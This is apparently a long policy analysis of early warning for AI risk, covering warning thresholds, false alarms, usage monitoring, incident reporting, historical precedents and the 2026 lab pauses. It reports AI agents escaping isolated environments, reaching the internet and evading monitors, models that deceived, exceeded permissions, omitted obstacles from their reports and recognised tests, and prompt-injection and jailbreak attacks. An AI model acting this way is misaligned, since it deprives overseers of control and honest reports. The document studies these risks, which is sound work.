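The lead time depends on where the developer places the threshold. One at the dangerous level itself gives none. Rearranging the formula shows how low it needs to be:

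warning level = dangerous level / 2^(response time / doubling time)

If a response takes seven months, the threshold should be about 30% of the dangerous level when capability doubles every four months, and about 20% when it doubles every three. So if growth speeds up, a threshold that was low enough last year may be too high this year, even though the dangerous level is the same.

OpenAI's cyber levels show how short the interval between one warning level and the next can be. Broadly, "High" covers models that could remove the main obstacles to large-scale hacking, and "Critical" covers those that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. The interval was just under seven months, so a response that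 took seven months would have finished slightly too late, even if it had begun on the day of the first announcement. Because the levels are descriptions rather than points on a scale, we cannot use them to calculate a doubling time or predict the length of the next such interval.

Thresholds described in words also leave room for disagreement about whether a model has crossed them. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI), quotes Ajeya Cotra on METR's findings at Anthropic. Based on her reading of the report and the company's safety policy, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". When a threshold depends on how someone interprets a word like "dramatic", the warning may come late, particularly if that person would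 then have to delay a product.

One way to deal with doubtful cases is to act unless tests can rule the danger out. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes three leading developers that added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help people make biological weapons. Developers that follow this rule miss fewer dangerous models but get more false alarms.

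### False alarms

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous systems are rare. Suppose 2% of AI systems are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of those but also 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 systems, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them and misses two. It also flags 49 of the 980 safe systems, so only 18 of the 67 flagged systems, or about 27%, are dangerous.

How much this matters depends on the response to an alarm. At 27%, a response is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is at least 3.7 times its cost. A two-week review would easily meet that standard for a possible attack on a power grid, but withdrawing a product that millions of people use might not. It therefore makes sense to respond first with something cheap, such as further testing, and for regulators to keep expensive measures for cases with stronger evidence.

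Suppose the regulator gives the 67 flagged systems a second test that is equally accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It would flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous systems and two or three of the 49 safe ones, so about 87% of the systems that failed both tests would be dangerous. But if the second test uses similar tasks, it may make the same mistakes and add almost no information. A different kind of evidence, such as a record of how people use the system, might be a better second check.

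Testing only the most capable systems also helps. If 20% of them are dangerous, about 82% of those the same test flags will be dangerous. But the regulator then has to choose the right group, and would miss a less capable system that becomes dangerous when somebody connects it to powerful tools.

There is also a trade-off between early and accurate warnings. A regulator who lowers the threshold to gain lead time will flag more systems that never cause harm. If three out of four alarms prove false, recipients may start to ignore them, which would make the longer lead time useless.

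### Patterns of use

Patterns of use show what people are trying to do with AI, which capability tests cannot. Examples include a rise in requests for help breaking into networks, or many new accounts asking for parts of the same attack. AI developers and hosting services can see these patterns in their logs, but governments and researchers usually see only what the companies choose to share. The signs appear after people have started using a system but sometimes before anyone is harmed, so they typically come later than a capability trend and earlier than an incident.

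OpenAI monitors accounts that it considers higher risk, and for Astra it extended this monitoring to cover more of each user's history. This matters because an attacker can split a harmful task into requests that look innocent separately. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, somebody who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. But the ten attempts would give the company several chances to notice the account, before or after one succeeded.

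Monitoring works badly against attackers who spread their requests over several companies, because each company sees only a few of them. It also fails once attackers download an AI model and run it on their own computers, because the developer can no longer see what they ask. The number of suspicious requests a developer sees may then fall while misuse is rising, and the developer could only find this out by comparing its logs with reports from victims or other companies. But sharing logs raises privacy problems, since most of the people in them have done nothing wrong.

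How much AI companies use their own AI is another possible sign, especially of AI speeding up its own development. OpenAI found that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at customer prices, 62% more than in September. Heavy use doesn't prove that the work is useful. Success rates are more informative because they show where people are still needed. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI thinks that AI companies should have to track and publish such figures. Each company now chooses what to measure and when to publish, so an outsider could not easily tell a slowdown in research from a change in how it is measured.

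### Incidents and near misses

An incident can warn others, though it comes too late for its own victims. It is also strong evidence, because it shows that the danger can arise in real conditions. But victims, developers and security firms may each see only part of an incident, may not recognise that AI was involved, and often have reasons to keep quiet.

Near misses are even more useful, since they are usually more common than disasters and do less harm. One near miss in aviation led to a reporting system that people often propose as a model for AI. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

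The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, pays for it, but NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, runs it. A report goes through several steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker describes what happened and gives contact details.
2. Analysts read the report, look for urgent dangers, and may call the person to ask for more detail.
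3. They return the contact details to the reporter and remove anything else that could identify the people involved.
4. If the danger needs attention, they send an alert to the regulator or to whoever can fix it.
5. They add reports to a public database, where researchers can look for patterns.

People have a good reason to take part because the regulator generally does not penalise somebody who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

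A confidential reporting system for AI might have helped at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff found the agents' message board but saw no need to stop the test. An engineer who disagreed could have reported the discovery to an outside body, which could then have warned other developers and asked OpenAI what else the agents could reach. The outside body would have had to act quickly, because the attack on Hugging Face began less than two weeks later.

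Copying the aviation system would be difficult, though. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide which one it was. And since reporting is voluntary, the number of reports cannot show how often something happens. A rise may mean more danger or just more willingness to report.

### Common forms and legal duties

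Reports from different countries are hard to combine if each describes an incident differently. As of early December 2026, attackers had recently used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post. Analysts would need comparable records of all three attacks to tell whether they had anything in common.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework in 2025. It has 29 criteria, only some of them mandatory, including what happened, how serious the harm was, whom it affected and what the AI system was doing. Countries can use the framework within their own laws, but it does not oblige anyone to report. The OECD distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm.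 It therefore counts a near miss as a hazard, although risk modellers use "hazard" to mean the source of the danger.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report after a developer learns of an incident. The shortest is two days, for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and the longest is 15 days, for some other harms. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so it leaves out most near misses.

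California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law also covers some incidents that have harmed nobody, such as an AI model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside testing and makes a catastrophe clearly more likely. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours.

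All these deadlines depend on somebody noticing the incident. In a 2026 case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the incident happened in June, was discovered in August and was reported to the government in September. A deadline that ran from discovery could have shortened only the delay between discovery and reporting. To discover the incident sooner, somebody would have had to be monitoring the right system in June. A capability that doubles every four months grows by nearly 70% in the roughly three months between the incident and the report, so the government would have been learning about AI as it was in June while facing considerably more capable systems.

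## Does finding problems early reduce later harm?

Finding a problem early reduces harm only if somebody acts on it and the action works. A fault is usually easiest to fix before people depend on the system that has to change. A developer can correct an unreleased AI model by training it further. Once businesses have built the model into their products, the developer has to change it without breaking those products, and if it has published the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. But early evidence is weaker, so acting early means spending some effort on problems that were never real.

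In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology scholar David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". Society can easily change a young technology but can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised decision-makers to favour choices they could reverse cheaply, so that their mistakes would matter less. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

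Writers on AI describe a similar "evidence dilemma". The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says that policymakers need evidence to make important decisions, but that evidence lags behind AI development and may arrive too late to use. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, while acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. AI also makes Collingridge's dilemma harder, because developers often replace a model before researchers have finished studying it.

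The UN panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It points to harder tests, methods for examining what happens inside AI models, and monitoring after release. These would produce good evidence sooner, but policymakers would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### When weak evidence is enough

Suppose an engineer suspects a fault in an AI system that hospitals use to schedule urgent treatment. The fault is real with probability p, and if it is real, it would do £20m of harm. The supplier can act now, which costs £1m and prevents 80% of the harm, leaving £4m. Or it can wait for proof. If the fault is real, the late repair costs £3m, because more hospitals depend on the system by then, and prevents only 30% of the harm, leaving £14m. If the fault isn't real, waiting costs nothing. The expected costs, in millions of pounds, are

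acting now: 1 + 4p

waiting for proof: 3p + 14p = 17p

These are equal when p = 1/13, or about 8%, so acting now is better whenever p is higher than that. Even if eleven out of twelve such suspicions were wrong, the supplier would save money on average by acting on all of them.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the harm were irreversible and continued for decades, making it ten times as large, the threshold would fall to 1/103, or about 1%. If instead a false alarm cost an extra £4m, because hospitals stopped using a working system and patients waited longer, the expected cost of acting now would be 1 + 4p + 4(1 − p), which is £5m whatever p is, and the threshold would rise to 5/17, or about 29%. The threshold would be higher still if nobody yet understood the fault well enough to fix it properly, so that acting early prevented only 30% of the harm. Bengio and colleagues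 point to this danger when they warn about acting too soon.

| Invented example | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 8% |
| Harm is irreversible and ten times as large | 1% |
| A false alarm costs an extra £4m | 29% |
| Early action prevents no more harm than late action | 33% |

The supplier can often investigate first. Suppose a two-week check costs £0.3m and reliably shows whether the fault is real, soon enough for a repair to work as well as it would today. The expected cost in £m is then 0.3 + 5p, where p is the probability that the fault is real. With the original figures, this is less than the expected cost of waiting if p is above 2.5%, and less than that of acting at once if p is below 70%.

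The supplier still has to estimate p. Past records may give a reasonable estimate for a familiar kind of software fault, but expert forecasts of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of 200, so some experts would advise the supplier to act and others to wait.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators' instruments led them to believe the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The plant released little radiation, but the clean-up took 14 years and cost roughly $1 billion.

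Engineers had already found both parts of this problem. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had concluded that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe breaks that had worried regulators most. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They were lucky, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes.

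In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the core. He wanted the company to send new instructions to every plant with its reactors. Another department had questions about his advice that nobody settled, and the instructions had not gone out when the accident happened 13 months later.

The problem had been detected, and responding to it would have taken few resources, but the operators at Three Mile Island never learned what had happened in Ohio. We can't be certain they would have followed the new instructions under pressure, but they took more than two hours to shut off the leak, which suggests they badly needed those instructions.

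The Reactor Safety Study did less to prevent the accident than it might have, partly because of a dispute over its figures. Reviewers had rightly criticized it for greatly understating its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. But the finding about small leaks did not depend on exact probabilities, so regulators could have acted on it anyway.

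Touzet and colleagues believe risk modelling is part of why nuclear power and aviation later became much safer. However, these industries also improved their equipment and training, so their safety records alone don't show how much of the improvement came from early warning.

### The 2008 financial crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, warnings did reach people with the power to act. In about 2000, Edward Gramlich, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, privately urged its chairman, Alan Greenspan, to send examiners into companies making risky mortgage loans, but Greenspan declined. In 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a meeting of central bankers that the financial industry rewarded people for taking hidden risks and that banks might stop lending to each other. Several attendees rejected his argument.

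In 1994, Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to ban unfair mortgage lending, but the Fed did not issue broad rules until July 2008. A majority of the official US inquiry concluded in 2011 that the financial crisis had been avoidable. On this evidence, the main failure was in the response. Stricter rules would have immediately reduced lenders' profits and kept some families from getting loans, while the benefit was uncertain and years away.

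People also detected less of the problem beforehand than it seems in hindsight. Rajan identified the incentives that made a crisis more likely, but he did not say when it would come or that American mortgages would start it. Anyone who warned about house prices early in the decade appeared to be wrong for several years. Regulators could not easily see which banks would fail together, because no one had complete information about what the banks owed each other.

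### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss.

The evidence then seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate had fallen to 2–4%. A government that had waited for scientists to agree might have lost interest. In 1985, however, British researchers reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third, a loss that no risk model had predicted.

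Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs had caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The treaty required countries to halve their CFC production by about the end of the century. As the evidence grew stronger, governments tightened this to an almost complete ban. NASA scientists later simulated a world without any limits on CFCs and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, although the hole will probably last until the 2060s.

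Scientists understood the basic chemistry early but found the ozone hole late, so the outcome depended on the quality of the response. It helped that only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and expected to be able to sell substitutes. The treaty also allowed for uncertainty, because governments started with a cut they could manage and agreed to review it regularly, much as Collingridge had advised.

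These three cases could easily make early warnings look more reliable than they are, because people tend to forget the warnings that come to nothing. In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never arrived, and the vaccine caused a paralysing illness in about one in every 100,000 people who received it. To estimate how often early action reduces harm, researchers would need to count such cases, as well as memos that gave warnings like Dunn's but turned out to be mistaken.

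### The pauses of 2026

AI companies acted on several warnings in 2026. Some came from tests before release, others from incidents.

| Action | What prompted it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks (announced 18 August) | The Hugging Face attack, and early signs that GPT-6 Astra had dangerous hacking abilities | Pause over |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (20 September) | An AI agent got around internet restrictions during training | Training resumed on 1 October |
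| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Internal tests before release | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic delays training its next main model by at least six weeks (announced 30 November) | No incident, according to Anthropic | Delay continues until at least January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August pause: the attack on Hugging Face, which had already done its damage, and evidence about Astra's abilities, which the company had found before releasing Astra. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards an AI model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. It said that it did not halt all research.

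OpenAI used the time to better isolate its test environments, remove shared services that agents might exploit, and extend its monitoring. Under the new rules, staff should pause an activity if the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This corrects the mistake made in June, when staff found the agents' message board and let the test continue.

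The changes did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access got around the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system that OpenAI has since built for stopping AI models. Once somebody decides to stop a model, the system takes at most 35 seconds. This would have made little difference in September if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding. But the AI model that monitors training can now trigger a stop itself, which could save much more time.

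The September pause is the best evidence that stopping to look for problems can find them. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company acknowledged that agents had broken out of their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had set up badly. OpenAI found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. It fixed the weaknesses and resumed training after 11 days, with the models cut off from the internet.

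One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. As at Babcock & Wilcox, a fix existed but had not reached the people who needed it. Brotli's developers have now released it. This probably made many companies safer, although we don't know whether attackers would otherwise have found the flaw.

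Outsiders have only partly checked the repairs. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of a company finding a problem before release. The model was due out in October, but in internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

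Jain also said that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that persistence can lead a model to ignore limits. OpenAI had seen this in another model built for long tasks. Earlier models stopped when they reached the edge of their isolated test environment, but this one often kept looking for a way out. OpenAI noticed this during internal use, before it gave more people access.

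OpenAI kept the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned.

It is unclear how much the extra time improved the model. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety document, which rates GPT-6.2 Astra about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, so its true behaviour may be worse than the results suggest. The published comparison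 is with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, so we can't tell how much OpenAI reduced the faults it had found.

The harm that these decisions avoided is unknown, because nobody can observe what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if millions of people had used it, or whether agents would have escaped again if training had continued in September. Scientists could simulate a world without the ozone treaty because they understood the chemistry, but nobody has a comparable model of AI agents. A developer could at least publish how often each version exceeded its permissions in the same tests, and then estimate how many such cases an early release would have caused, though not how much damage those cases would have done.

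### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay came earliest in the process, before the company had trained the model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building an AI model, from November to January. Amodei wanted stronger safeguards first, and said the company would wait longer if they were not good enough by January. He stressed that no incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects have continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

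Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. It has also fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. That number is a poor measure of how much safer the company is, because one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of minor ones.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to help build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to investor pressure. Since a METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, 14 days might be enough for one outside test but probably not for fixing any problems it reveals.

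Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios, says that staff at both companies had found some unreleased models harder to control, and that a few of these might never reach the public. The companies had discussed keeping future models in-house or stopping the training of more advanced ones, but neither had announced such a policy. Keeping a model in-house would still leave some of the danger in place, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

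### The case against acting early

Acting early takes money and time even when the warning is right. OpenAI described the "great cost and delays" of its new security rules. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts estimated that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack alone had cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and OpenAI has to pay for it for as long as the monitoring continues, even if there is never another attack.

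Delays also postpone benefits. The UN panel describes how AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease linked to diabetes, saving thousands from preventable blindness. If a pause held back a tool like this by six weeks, some patients might lose their sight. But the pauses of 2026 applied to the most advanced general-purpose models, and hospitals could keep using the tools they already had. Delay would do much more harm if a regulator suspended every medical use of AI because of a fault in one product.

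A company that pauses may also lose customers to its competitors. Anthropic launched a new model on the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out. Some investors were already disappointed with OpenAI, whose operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in one quarter. So far there is little sign that the delay did lasting damage, since OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Longer pauses might be more expensive.

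Commercial pressure also gives people reason to doubt companies' explanations for their pauses. Some online commenters suspected the August announcement was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. The discovery of the Brotli flaw makes these suspicions less plausible for the September pause, but outsiders usually can't tell a safety delay from an ordinary one.

False alarms do more harm if they make people less likely to respond to the next warning. In the hospital example, acting early on a real fault saves £12m by reducing the total cost from £17m to £5m. Suppose each false alarm makes the supplier 10 percentage points less likely to act on the next warning, and the next fault is real. The false alarm then adds an expected £1.2m to later costs, more than the £1m spent on responding to it. Including this raises the probability of a real fault needed to justify acting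 from about 8% to about 15%. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could have this problem if most alerts turn out to be harmless.

The strongest objection to the pauses is that a company acting alone may achieve very little. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that stops while others continue will fall behind without making the world safer. The report therefore proposes that laboratories in several countries pause together, with a way to verify the pause.

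How much one company's pause reduces harm depends on the source of the danger. OpenAI could repair its own research environments without other companies stopping, and the repairs made its agents less likely to escape, regardless of what its competitors did. But a pause does much less to stop criminals, who can switch to another company's model.

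## Who already assesses AI risk internationally?

Laboratories in several countries are unlikely to pause together unless their governments agree that the danger justifies it. Six international efforts already supply part of what those governments would need to reach that agreement. A United Nations panel and the International AI Safety Report assess the scientific evidence. A network of government institutes works on methods for testing AI models, and the OECD collects information about incidents. The United States and China have agreed to open a channel for discussing incidents. In the Singapore Consensus, scientists try to agree on which safety research to do first.

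| | What it produces | Confidential evidence | Likelihood and severity | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Annual report, and briefs on urgent topics | No right to any; relies on existing research | Mostly describes risks in words; no probability for a severe loss of control | No; informs a UN meeting |
| International AI Safety Report | Annual report, with shorter updates | No right to any; relies on existing research | Mainly summarises other people's evidence | No |
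| Network of institutes | Joint tests, and guidance on testing | Some members test unreleased AI models, but the joint tests use public benchmarks | Neither; measures how AI models perform | No |
| OECD | Incident framework and database | Mostly press reports and voluntary answers from companies | Severity of past incidents | No |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Private talks | Whatever each government chooses to share | None published | No known duty |
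| Singapore Consensus | Research priorities, and principles for managing AI agents | None | Neither | No |

Since nobody has to act on any of this work, its influence depends on whether governments trust it.

### How states voted on the UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. It adopted the founding resolution without a vote, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*. The agreement broke down in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's 40 members for three years. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members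 recorded no vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The American representative called the panel and the related Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will shape economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, because its mandate is to assess evidence without recommending policies. But the American concern about where the panel might lead has some basis, because some supporters hope its work will lead to common rules. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, linked its support to a call for comprehensive international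 frameworks.

Other supporters had different reasons. Spain's representative argued that no state can govern AI alone. China wanted the panel to focus on helping poorer countries build expertise. Britain said the reports would be useful only if people trusted the panel's independence, and urged the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it believed the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

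The United States has only one vote in 193, but its objection matters more than most. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models. Without American support, the panel can still review published research, and two of its members are from the United States. But it will find it harder to obtain confidential evidence from American developers.

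Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Under the panel's rules, members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN can neither direct their work nor change their findings. But politics still affects who becomes a member, as the vote showed.

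### What the scientific assessments find

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. It plans a fuller report for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. It also found that outsiders can turn agents against their users. In one study, attackers hid commands in documents and code that AI coding agents read, and the agents ran the commands in up to 84% of attempts. That is the highest rate the panel reports, so the usual rate may be lower.

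Several of the panel's findings concern AI ecosystems. The panel concluded that testing an AI model alone is not enough, and that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. Like Hammond and colleagues, it found tests of single agents inadequate. It also reported that a single company has at least 80% of the world market at several steps in the supply chain, including the design of AI chips and the production of the most advanced ones. The panel discusses these markets mostly in terms of economic and political power, but a risk modeller could use the same figures to look for components whose failure would affect many others at once.

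The panel includes experts from 37 countries, which may have helped it notice harms that English-language tests would miss. One of its examples is Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about intravenous insecticides. The panel also found that AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages for which developers have little training data, so a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tigrinya.

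The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel, as thirty countries agreed to develop it at the Bletchley summit in Britain in 2023. The UK government states that neither governments nor industry influenced the content of the first full edition, although the writers considered comments from companies and civil society. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also chairs this report. In the second edition, from February 2026, he and his colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also found that AI models had become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

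Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Whether this was a loss of control depends partly on the definition. Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The attack probably does not meet that definition, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down. In its September press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the UN panel uses a broader definition, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The attack might meet this one, because the agents evaded their restrictions for days. Two experts with the same beliefs could therefore give very different probabilities for a loss of control in 2027 if they used different definitions.

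Both groups acknowledge that their evidence often arrives late, and the UN panel describes other gaps. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but that the extent of this danger is poorly understood. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, codes and voluntary commitments, and found little evidence of how well they work. Government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Studies of AI's effects come mainly from rich, English-speaking countries.

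Neither assessment is a risk model. In its summary, the UN panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it gives no probability. Its co-chair Maria Ressa said the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it also limits what the panel can report. Forty experts may agree that AI models can recognise tests, but they are unlikely to agree on the probability of a catastrophe, because forecasters differ so widely. They could instead publish the range of their answers, which would at least show governments how much experts disagree.

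The agreement between the two assessments is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because they share a chair and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several important points, including the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A government that reads both will often be reading the same evidence twice. The UN panel adds most where it covers new topics, such as languages, children's rights and the attack on Hugging Face. Its brief on the attack came out 67 days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, much sooner than an annual report would have.

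### Testing AI models together

Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The new name reflects a focus on measuring AI models (UKTN, *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*, 2025). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

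The institutes have run three joint tests. The third examined AI agents, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes it as the largest. In one part, led by Singapore, institutes tested whether two AI models would leak sensitive information or assist fraud while using software tools. They used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and human reviewers and other AI models judged the results.

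The agents often behaved unsafely. In their best languages, one model passed about 57% of the tasks and the other about 35%. In an earlier joint test based on conversations, the highest pass rates were around 99%. The two tests used different AI models and topics, so the gap is not a precise measure of how much more dangerous agents are. But it suggests that a model that gives safe answers in conversation may still act unsafely when it can use tools.

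The AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% of the time in one case and 28% in the other, and in most languages they were more lenient. Errors of this size could hide real differences between models. Suppose human reviewers find that a model passes 35% of its tasks, and an AI judge wrongly passes it on another 23%. Its measured pass rate would be 58%, and the weaker model would look about as safe as the stronger one. In practice some errors would go the other way, so the effect would be smaller. Even so, two countries using different judges could reach different conclusions about the same AI model.

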